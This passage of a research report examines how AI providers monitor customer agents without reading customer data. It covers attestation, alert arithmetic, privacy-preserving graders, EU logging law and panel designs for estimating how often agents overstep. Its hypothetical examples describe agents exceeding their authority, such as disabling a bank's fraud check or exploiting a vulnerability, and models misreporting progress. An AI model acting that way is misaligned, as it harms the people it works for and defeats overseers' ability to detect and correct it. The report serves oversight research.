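| What the provider receives | Alert and metadata | Category and severity of the alert |
| What the customer receives | Safety Case with transcript identifiers | Full alert |
| Who reads flagged text | Customer's staff, who report back | Customer's staff, who may share it |
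| Training on the content | None, for models or classifiers | None, unless the customer opts in |
| Published outside audit | None known | None known |

The two companies differ most in what happens after an alert. Anthropic asks the customer for a verdict on each case. OpenAI has described only a voluntary reply from the customer, so it may never learn whether an alert was correct.

### What protected hardware could prove

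Both companies promise that no employee can read the content. A customer can check part of that promise. The bank's cloud account can log each time the monitoring software reads a file or uses a key, and the bank can revoke the software's access. But the bank can't see what the software does with the text after decrypting it. It also has to trust how the provider handles each prompt before moving it to storage.

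Confidential computing, which runs software in protected hardware so that the machine's operator cannot read the data, could narrow this gap. The processor encrypts the software's working memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The customer still needs to know what software is running inside, which attestation proves in four steps.

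1. When the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
3. The bank's program checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version the bank has approved.
4. If they match, the program sends its data encrypted so that only this environment can open it. If they don't, it sends nothing.

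A matching hash shows which program is running, but not whether that program behaves as promised. For that, somebody the bank trusts has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the same hash. They would check, for instance, that the monitor can send out only an alert's category and severity. If there were 20 categories and 5 levels of severity, an alert could have 100 possible values, which is less than 7 bits of information and too little to reveal a client's name or a line of payments code.

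Software updates complicate this because each new version of the monitor has a new hash, so the bank must either approve every update or trust someone else to do it. A new attack may require an update the same day, which leaves little time for outside review. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals, incidents and whom each party must trust. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali still argues that these techniques give guarantees that people can audit and that are stronger than those of policy alone.

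OpenAI is already testing confidential computing for running the model itself. Its Private Inference service is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even during processing, which neither ZDR nor PSP does. OpenAI showed the service at its developer conference on 29 September, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers had begun testing it. Faisal (2026) cautions in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the protection is only as reliable as the hardware's attestation, and that security researchers will look for gaps. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, the customers, the price or a launch date.

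Private Inference would make attestation more important for safety monitoring too. If OpenAI can't see a prompt during processing, any request-level check has to run inside the protected environment alongside the model. If a check failed, OpenAI's engineers could not look at the example to find out why.

Neither company appears to have published an attestation scheme or an outside audit for EFS or PSP themselves, so outsiders must rely on the companies' descriptions and on what customers say about their own storage logs. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible, since security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, but that verification is the hard part.

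### Objections, and how the companies answer them

One objection is that the provider's software still reads everything. Both companies reply that only automated systems have access, that customers hold the keys and that nobody trains on the content without permission. This only partly answers the objection, because monitoring software can now reread a prompt for weeks, whereas under ordinary ZDR the prompt was gone in seconds.

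Keeping the records with the customer still removes some dangers. A thief who broke into the provider's archive would not find the bank's conversations there. A court that ordered the provider to preserve its logs, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025, could not make it preserve files it does not hold. But this arrangement does not stop attackers from copying prompts on the way in, as happened at the hosts in Moore's experiment with planted secrets.

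Critics also worry about false alarms. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details of how PSP would handle them. Even an accurate monitor can raise many false alarms, because most sessions are harmless. Suppose the bank's agents run 100,000 sessions a month and something goes seriously wrong in 10 of them. If the monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest, the bank's staff receive about 109 alerts, of which about 100 are false. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any monitor for rare events.

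Anthropic says the customer's own staff should review flags, both to confirm real misuse and to clear false positives. OpenAI says customers can appeal. But if the bank's security team asks an agent to attack a copy of the payments system, as such teams routinely do, OpenAI may see only a severe alert about cyberattacks. To prove that the work was legitimate, the bank might have to hand over the text it wanted to protect. It can refuse, but it may have to decide while its account is suspended.

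The third complaint is that both systems move work to the customer. Help Net Security told security teams in September that they now had to staff the alert queue under EFS, and Gogia similarly argues that ZDR moves the burden of forensic work instead of removing it. Anthropic replies that customers asked for this, since many already have staff cleared for such work. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial".

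That is a good answer for a large bank with a round-the-clock security team. A start-up with 12 employees may have nobody to review 25 alerts a week, and it is unclear what Anthropic does when a customer misses the seven-day deadline. Customers also have a conflict of interest. A manager who finds that an employee used Claude to attack a competitor may prefer to close the case as a false alarm, and Anthropic would have only metadata to challenge that decision.

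EFS could also help the customer investigate the misuse of a stolen API key. Under ordinary ZDR, the bank has no transcript of the requests a thief makes with its key. EFS should write those requests to the bank's storage, provided that the key belongs to a workspace covered by EFS. The bank could then read what the thief asked for, if it can open the files.

Separate storage may make it harder to follow an attacker from one customer to another. The activist who ran a campaign on stolen keys switched between keys belonging to different customers, so under EFS each customer's storage would hold only part of the campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe linking activity across accounts, but neither has explained whether the software can do this across different companies' content or only across accounts within one company. The provider could compare alerts, but several cyber alerts in a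 week would not show that the same person was behind them.

### Why alerts are not rates

A count of alerts is not enough to work out how often agents misbehave. If Anthropic learns only that EFS produced 109 alerts at the bank in a month, it cannot tell whether the behaviour is common or very rare, because the bank might have run 1,000 sessions or 10 million.

Let *N* be the number of sessions checked and *p* the true share in which the agent seriously oversteps. The monitor flags a share *s* of those sessions and, wrongly, a share *f* of the others. The expected number of alerts is

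*A* = *N*[*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*],

which rearranges to

*p* = (*A*/*N* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

In the invented example, *N* is 100,000, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.001. With 109 alerts, the formula gives the correct rate of about 10 in 100,000. But the estimate is very sensitive to *f*. If a researcher believed that the monitor wrongly flagged 0.9 in 1,000 harmless sessions instead of 1 in 1,000, she would estimate about 21 in 100,000, about twice the true rate. If she believed it wrongly flagged 1.1 in 1,000, her estimate would be negative.

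Comparisons between models also become less reliable. Suppose the bank switches to a new model that oversteps twice as often, while the number of sessions and the monitor's quality stay the same.

| Invented figures for one month | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions checked | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions in which the agent seriously oversteps | 10 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 9 | 18 |
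| False alerts | 100 | 100 |
| All alerts | 109 | 118 |

Misbehaviour has doubled and, as expected, so has the number of correct alerts. But the total number of alerts has risen by only 8%, which could easily be chance.

Anthropic's request for verdicts is therefore the most useful part of EFS for a researcher. If the bank's staff sort the 109 alerts correctly and confirm 9 cases, the agent overstepped in at least 9 of the 100,000 sessions. The true number could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases. With only 9 confirmed cases, the underlying rate of confirmed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 17 in 100,000. The verdicts would still provide direct evidence about the hidden group, whose rate of overstepping can't be bounded from the visible conversations.

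Turning the minimum into an estimate requires knowing *s*, the share of cases the monitor catches. Finding the missed cases means reading sessions the monitor did not flag. Under EFS, Anthropic's staff are not allowed to read those sessions, and the seven-day review gives the bank's staff no reason to.

Even the number of sessions may be hard to obtain. Anthropic can count requests, but it acknowledged in its study of agent autonomy that it has no reliable way to link ordinary API requests into sessions. The transcript identifiers in a Safety Case show that EFS groups content somehow, though a "transcript" might be one request, one agent's conversation or a whole job with several agents. The rate depends on which unit is counted. If the bank's 100,000 sessions contained 5 million requests, the same 9 cases would be 9 per 100,000 sessions or 0.18 per 100,000 requests.

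Neither company appears to have published how many alerts its system has produced, how many sessions it has checked or what share of alerts customers confirmed. Anthropic's lack of figures is not surprising, because the public test of EFS had been running for only about a week at the start of December.

### Which behaviour the monitors are built to notice

Both systems are meant to catch misbehaviour by agents as well as misuse by humans. Help Net Security reports that EFS can flag agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software vulnerability to enter an internal database. OpenAI wants PSP to help keep agents within their intended authority. If these monitors work, a provider could for the first time learn that an agent had seriously overstepped its authority inside a bank, even though the provider's staff cannot read the bank's conversations.

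However, the published examples are severe and resemble attacks. The bank's agent doesn't need to exploit a vulnerability to switch off the fraud check, because the bank has given it permission to edit that code. Whether the agent has overstepped depends on what the engineer asked for and what the check does. A monitor built to recognise intrusions might catch nearly all of them but almost none of these edits. In the formula above, *s* would then be high for intrusions and close to zero for the edits, and no one could tell this from the alerts.

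The limits on how Anthropic may use the content make this harder to fix. Anthropic has promised not to train classifiers on EFS data, so if the bank's staff discovered an overstep the monitor had missed, it could not add that conversation to the monitor's training examples. It could instead train the monitor on an artificial example written from the bank's description, but that example might lack the details of the old payments code that made the overstep hard to spot.

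The same limits probably rule out a replay test. Abdullahi reports that EFS uses customer content only for automated safety monitoring. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic could argue that the vaguer phrase "safety work" allowed it to replay stored conversations with a new model, but it would find it much harder to describe a forecast of an unreleased model's behaviour as monitoring. PSP, as OpenAI describes it, is no more permissive, because its systems discard the text after analysis and keep only signals about abuse.

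Those signals are too narrow to answer most questions about behaviour. An alert's category and severity can't show whether the engineer had forbidden the edit, whether the agent admitted it afterwards or whether the bank's instructions had urged it to persist. A provider could add more detail to each alert, but every added field would reveal more about the bank.

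## Proposals for measuring behaviour without handing over the data

The provider may have no record of the bank's agent, but the bank can keep a complete one, and some firms already do. Uber records AI agents' sessions on its staff's MacBooks and keeps the data for 13 months, according to *ADR* (2026), which describes the company's system for detecting attacks on its agents. Only Uber's security staff can read the data. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says outside observers can see almost nothing of the agents that companies run for their own use. Measuring these agents' behaviour therefore depends on the customer's cooperation, and the proposals differ mainly in what the customer would have to do.

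| Option | Status | What it would measure | Main cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing data with the provider | OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes | Behaviour in the shared sessions | Confidentiality of those sessions |
| Panel of consenting firms | One proposal, for measuring adoption of AI | Rates across the member firms | Staff time and legal review |
| One logged workspace | The settings exist; sending random jobs there is an original sketch | Rate in a sample of the firm's jobs | Storage of that sample by the provider |
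| Duty to report failures | Other industries have one; the contract term is an original sketch | Minimum number of serious failures | Legal exposure |
| Tests and graders the customer runs | Tools exist; pooling the results is an original sketch | Rates in test scenarios or real logs | Computing and staff time |
| Grader beside the data | Google runs one on consumer data; using it for agents is an original sketch | Counts that no person reads the text to produce | Set-up, and less exact figures |
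| Outside evaluators on site | Trials with medical data and secret test questions; reading agents' logs is an original sketch | Accuracy of the grader and severity of failures | Access for outsiders |

"Original sketch" marks a design with no known published source.

### Sharing data with the provider

Since December 2024, OpenAI has offered API customers free use in return for data. Eligible customers get up to 1 million free tokens (the word fragments used to measure text) a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Customers in the two lowest usage tiers get a quarter as much. OpenAI may use the shared data to find usage patterns, measure the quality of its models, and inform later evaluation and training. Those uses appear to cover a replay test.

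These terms exclude the bank. Neither Enterprise customers nor those with ZDR can share their prompts and responses this way, and OpenAI tells participants not to include confidential or proprietary information. The free tokens don't cover tool use or any GPT-6 model. They would also be of little use to a firm that runs agents. A job of 200 requests, each with 50,000 tokens of history, would use 10 million tokens, or ten days' allowance on a larger model.

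Anthropic's programme covers agents directly. According to *About the Development Partner Program*, firms that join let Anthropic use their Claude Code sessions to improve its services, including by training models. Anthropic keeps the sessions for up to two years, even if the firm leaves earlier, and the document mentions no payment. The programme also excludes customers with ZDR.

Firms with little to protect are the most likely to join either programme, so their sessions are a poor guide to what agents do at banks. Even so, Anthropic's programme could provide complete agent jobs from outside an AI company, which OpenAI's replay tests lacked.

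### Panels, logged workspaces and a duty to report

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) is the closest published design to a panel. Young, a consultant, invites firms to measure how far their staff have adopted AI. His software runs inside each firm, and the raw records never leave. The firm contributes only totals for groups of staff, which a neutral body would hold. The firm gets its own results and early access to the comparison figures. Young has tested the software only on artificial data.

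Young also proposes recording what becomes of each agent's work. The agent may finish without review, or a person may accept the result, override it, take over the task or abandon it. Frequent overrides could mean that the agent oversteps, though staff may prefer their own answers. Young warns that staff who approve everything without looking would make an agent seem successful. He has not built this, partly because many firms do not record whether a person later changed the agent's work.

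Employees may object that the same records let managers watch them. To address this, *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a proposal for logging coding agents, would set minimum group sizes, ban the use of the figures to rank individuals and let each developer choose whether to take part. But that choice introduces another source of bias, because developers whose agents cause trouble may opt out.

A firm could instead let the provider store a small part of its traffic. OpenAI already lets a customer turn ZDR off for a single project. In this report's own sketch, the bank's program picks 1% of the agent's jobs at random and sends them to a logged project. Random selection makes the rate of oversteps in those jobs an unbiased estimate of the rate in all the bank's jobs. If the bank runs 100,000 jobs a month, the provider gets 1,000, and finding no oversteps among them would put the upper limit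 on the rate at about 300 in 100,000. A sample of that size is enough to detect common oversteps but not rare ones.

The bank's lawyers would object that a random 1% sample includes confidential payments code. The bank could hold those jobs back, but then the sample would no longer represent them. The bank would also have to agree to research use. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a firm that keeps ZDR on its other projects could share data from this one.

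Customers could be required to report incidents while keeping the transcripts themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reports from AI developers and the businesses that use their models would help regulators and industry learn from incidents. One way to do this, which is our own sketch, is for a provider to make ZDR conditional on the customer reporting every serious agent failure it finds. Each report would describe the instruction and what the agent did, but leave out the code.

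Such a rule penalises firms that look for failures, because what they report could be used against them in court. The California report notes that some reporting systems accept anonymous or confidential reports. Allowing these would reduce the legal risk, but a firm that never checks its agent would still have nothing to report. The contract should also require firms to report the number of sessions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that incident counts alone cannot distinguish more harmful systems from more widely used ones.

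### Tests and graders that customers run

The bank could run a supplied set of tests on its own agent, with its own instructions and a copy of its code, and return only the scores. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026) allows something similar for agents that defend against cyberattacks. A firm uses the same testing software as everyone else but supplies its own private data and expected answers. The scores stay out of public comparisons, which protects the firm but prevents researchers from pooling them. Pooling would also require some scenarios common to all firms, because a bank with a high failure rate might otherwise just have written harder tests.

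Grading real logs would show how often the agent fails in ordinary work. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* is a free tool that searches agents' transcripts using a language model or fixed text patterns. It accepts records from Claude Code and several commercial logging services. It can also handle jobs with several agents or shortened histories, which complicate request-level checks. The UK's AI Security Institute helped build it so that others could review their own transcripts, and notes that such a review can show whether a model misreports progress or leaves out important information.

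In an original sketch, the bank would use such a tool as follows.

1. A neutral body publishes one version of the grader and a written definition of an overstep.
2. The bank runs the grader on all of a month's sessions, or on a random sample.
3. Its staff read the flagged sessions and confirm or reject each one.
4. To find out how many cases the grader misses, staff also run it on artificial sessions that contain known oversteps.
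5. The bank returns the number of sessions graded, the number of confirmed cases, and the results on the artificial sessions.

If the grader catches 150 of 200 artificial cases, it catches about 75% of cases like them, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 81%. Six confirmed cases would then imply about eight real ones. This estimate will be too low if real oversteps are harder to spot than the artificial ones.

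The bank pays for computing and staff time. It could run the grading model under its existing ZDR agreement so that no new company receives the text. It couldn't use batch processing, because ZDR doesn't cover it.

Customers who grade their own sessions may leave out embarrassing ones. The provider could catch large omissions, because it knows how many requests it answered. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a similar check for a marketplace of agents, in which the customer reports total results and the agent's operator may confirm the number of calls. But if a customer removed five bad sessions from 100,000, the request count would hardly change.

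Honest firms can also get wrong answers from faulty logs. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by the software that runs coding agents and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Some omitted actions the model had requested, and others attributed the software's own text to the model. One program, SWE-agent, produced 31 of the 33. Two banks using the same model could therefore report different rates of the same behaviour only because their agent software keeps different records.

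### Grading software beside the data

Google has built a system in which software classifies private text and releases only totals. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic.

1. The user's device encrypts the transcript and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it.
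2. A key service in protected hardware gives the decryption key only to those programs.
3. A small language model, also in protected hardware, assigns the transcript a topic. The software then resets the model's memory before the next transcript.
4. Another program adds up the topics, adds random noise and releases the totals.

Outsiders can read the source code and check that the approved programs match it. In an example devised for this report, a bank's program would check whether the agent exceeded its instructions, then return the number of cases where it did and the number of sessions checked. EFS and PSP already put monitoring software close to customers' data, but neither company has described such a count.

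The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the published result would be almost as likely if any one record were different. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the formal definition. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, *M* the program that produces the result, and *S* any set of possible results. The program is private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

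A smaller *ε* gives more privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for exceptions. In one standard method for counts, where *δ* is zero, the noise added to the count has a standard deviation of √2/*ε*. That is about 1.4 cases at *ε* = 1 but about 35 at *ε* = 0.04, which is enough to hide 20 real oversteps.

Google has used a budget that strict. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation …* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations and keeps the total *ε* for all its figures to 0.04 or less. It also leaves out groups with fewer than 50 conversations. This method works well for common uses of an image generator, but it would remove rare misbehaviour from the results.

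A researcher could accept a larger *ε*, but the bank might also want to hide whether it had any cases. The noise must then be large enough to mask everything one firm could contribute. If each firm's count is capped at ten cases, the noise is ten times as large, about 14 cases at *ε* = 1.

Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet prevent leaks through clues such as processing times. Their model, Gemma 3 4B, is also much smaller than the models that run coding agents, and might not follow a job with 200 requests. Google plans to use larger models on protected graphics chips. Nobody at Google can open a transcript to check a doubtful label, but the bank could do so in its own log. The system also limits how often it can use each transcript, so a researcher who thinks of a new question later may have to wait for new data.

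Under Private Retention, its encrypted alternative to ZDR, OpenAI may keep flagged content, as well as a sample of requests for automated safety review. If the sample is random, OpenAI's software could use it to estimate how often a behaviour occurs without staff reading the text. However, OpenAI doesn't say how it chooses the sample, and a single request is harder to interpret than the whole job it belongs to.

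### Outside evaluators inside the customer's systems

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes MedPerf, a platform from the benchmarking group MLCommons that takes medical AI models to the institutions holding private data and tests them there, so the data doesn't leave. As a suggestion original to this report, evaluators could work inside a bank in the same way, reading its agents' logs there and taking away only figures.

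Reading sessions is slow. Two evaluators who each read 50 sessions a day for 20 working days would cover 2,000, and finding no oversteps would put the upper limit on the rate at 150 in 100,000. Their time would be better spent checking a grader's decisions and judging how serious the confirmed cases were. The bank would have to give outsiders access to its clients' information, as banks already do for auditors and financial supervisors, who have legal duties of secrecy.

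*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of outside audit, from a few weeks' work to years of oversight. At the second level, auditors would see samples of training and testing logs. But these are audits of AI companies, so under ZDR an auditor would find no customer transcripts.

Protected hardware could make a replay test possible without either side revealing its secrets. Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons. The test ran inside protected hardware, where Google could not read the questions and the evaluators could not copy the model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial by the software non-profit OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic, which used a public model and dataset as stand-ins.

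In a variant sketched for this report, the bank would supply the openings of its recorded conversations instead of the test questions, and the provider would supply an unreleased model. A grader inside the hardware would score the model's new replies and release only a rate. Before releasing the model, the provider could therefore run a replay test on work done under ZDR.

The trial shows that this is still far off. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many linked machines. The evaluators had to accept some Google code they could not inspect, and Google's own services checked the hardware's proof of what was running. Protection slowed the computing by less than 5%, but the legal agreements and code review took a lot of work. Replaying an agent's job would still require the bank's code and simulated tools.

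### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some customers to keep logs whatever their provider stores. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must normally keep them for at least six months, compared with 30 days under EFS.

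In these articles, "provider" means the company responsible for the finished system. A bank that builds a high-risk system on Claude and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer, while Anthropic supplies only the model. The bank must therefore keep the logs, and regulators can ask for them, but these articles give Anthropic no right to use them.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties would cover a hospital's agent that decides which emergency patients to treat first, but probably not the bank's agent, because repairing payments code is not a listed use. Even where the duties apply, the law requires a record of relevant events, which may not include the full conversation a researcher needs.

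Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Measure 3.5 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets monitoring duties for companies whose models pose systemic risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the information this monitoring uses, including how businesses have integrated a model, logs of what agents do, and incidents. Under ZDR, a provider can count requests, but it has to ask the customer for the agent's log. The code gives the provider a reason to ask but does not require the customer to share the log.

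*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) notes that the Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. If the bank noticed the disabled fraud check before losing any money, it would probably have nothing to report, even if its agent were high-risk. There is also no agreed method for turning logs into rates. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI after release and recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

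### Forty firms and two million sessions

Suppose that 40 firms with ZDR run the same grader and each returns counts from 50,000 agent sessions, so the panel covers 2 million sessions. All figures in this example are invented. If the panel finds no oversteps and the grader misses none, the upper limit on the rate is 0.15 in 100,000. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the panel should find about 20 cases, which would put the rate between about 0.6 and 1.5 in 100,000.

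Staff would have to check the results, because a grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 sessions produces 2,000 false alarms across the panel, against 20 real cases. Each firm would need to read about 50 sessions, which even a small firm could manage.

The range of 0.6 to 1.5 assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions at the same firm share code, instructions and tools. Suppose the agent oversteps only at firms with a certain kind of old code. One firm in 20 has it, and at those firms the agent oversteps in 20 of every 100,000 sessions, so the overall average is still 1 in 100,000. A typical panel of 40 firms would include two with the old code and find about ten cases at each. But there is about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that none of the 40 has it, and the panel would then find nothing in 2 million sessions. If the sessions were independent, the chance of finding nothing would be about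 2 in a billion.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of sessions per firm and *ρ* is the correlation between two sessions at the same firm. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of independent sessions that would estimate the average equally well. In this example *ρ* is only about 0.00019, but *m* is so large that the design effect is 10.5.

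| Panel | Total sessions | Equivalent independent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 firms, 50,000 sessions each | 2 million | About 190,000 |
| 40 firms, 100,000 sessions each | 4 million | About 200,000 |
| 80 firms, 50,000 sessions each | 4 million | About 380,000 |

Recruiting more firms helps far more than collecting more sessions from each. Even 80 firms would provide fewer than the roughly 600,000 independent sessions needed to show that the hidden rate is less than twice a visible rate of 1 in 100,000.

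Relying on volunteers causes a different error, which more sessions or more volunteers would not necessarily reduce. Suppose the 40 firms are a tenth of a provider's ZDR customers and all the customers run equally many sessions. If the rate is 1 in 100,000 among the volunteers and 5 in 100,000 among the rest, the overall rate is 4.6 in 100,000, but the volunteers' data would not reveal this. The estimate could be too low in this way if firms with careful staff and good logs find it easiest to join, but it could also be too high if firms join to get help after an incident.

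Withdrawals could be even more damaging. In the example with old code, two firms typically have all 20 cases. If both leave after seeing their results, the panel reports no cases in 1.9 million sessions. Young's proposal would make this kind of loss more likely because it lets firms control what is published about their own deployments. A panel that measures misbehaviour would need firms to commit, before they run the grader, to returning their counts.

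The provider approves every ZDR customer, so it could choose 40 at random from its list. A final suggestion, original to this report, is that the provider could make occasional participation a condition of ZDR. Some customers might then move to a competitor without that condition, a risk Anthropic also took with its retention rule. If participation stayed voluntary and ten of the 40 refused, researchers would know the refusal rate and could compare those ten with the other 30 by industry, model and number of requests.

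Random selection would remove the bias from volunteering if every chosen firm took part, but 40 firms would still be a small sample. Even if none of them had a case, as many as 7% of the provider's ZDR customers could still have the old code that makes the agent overstep.
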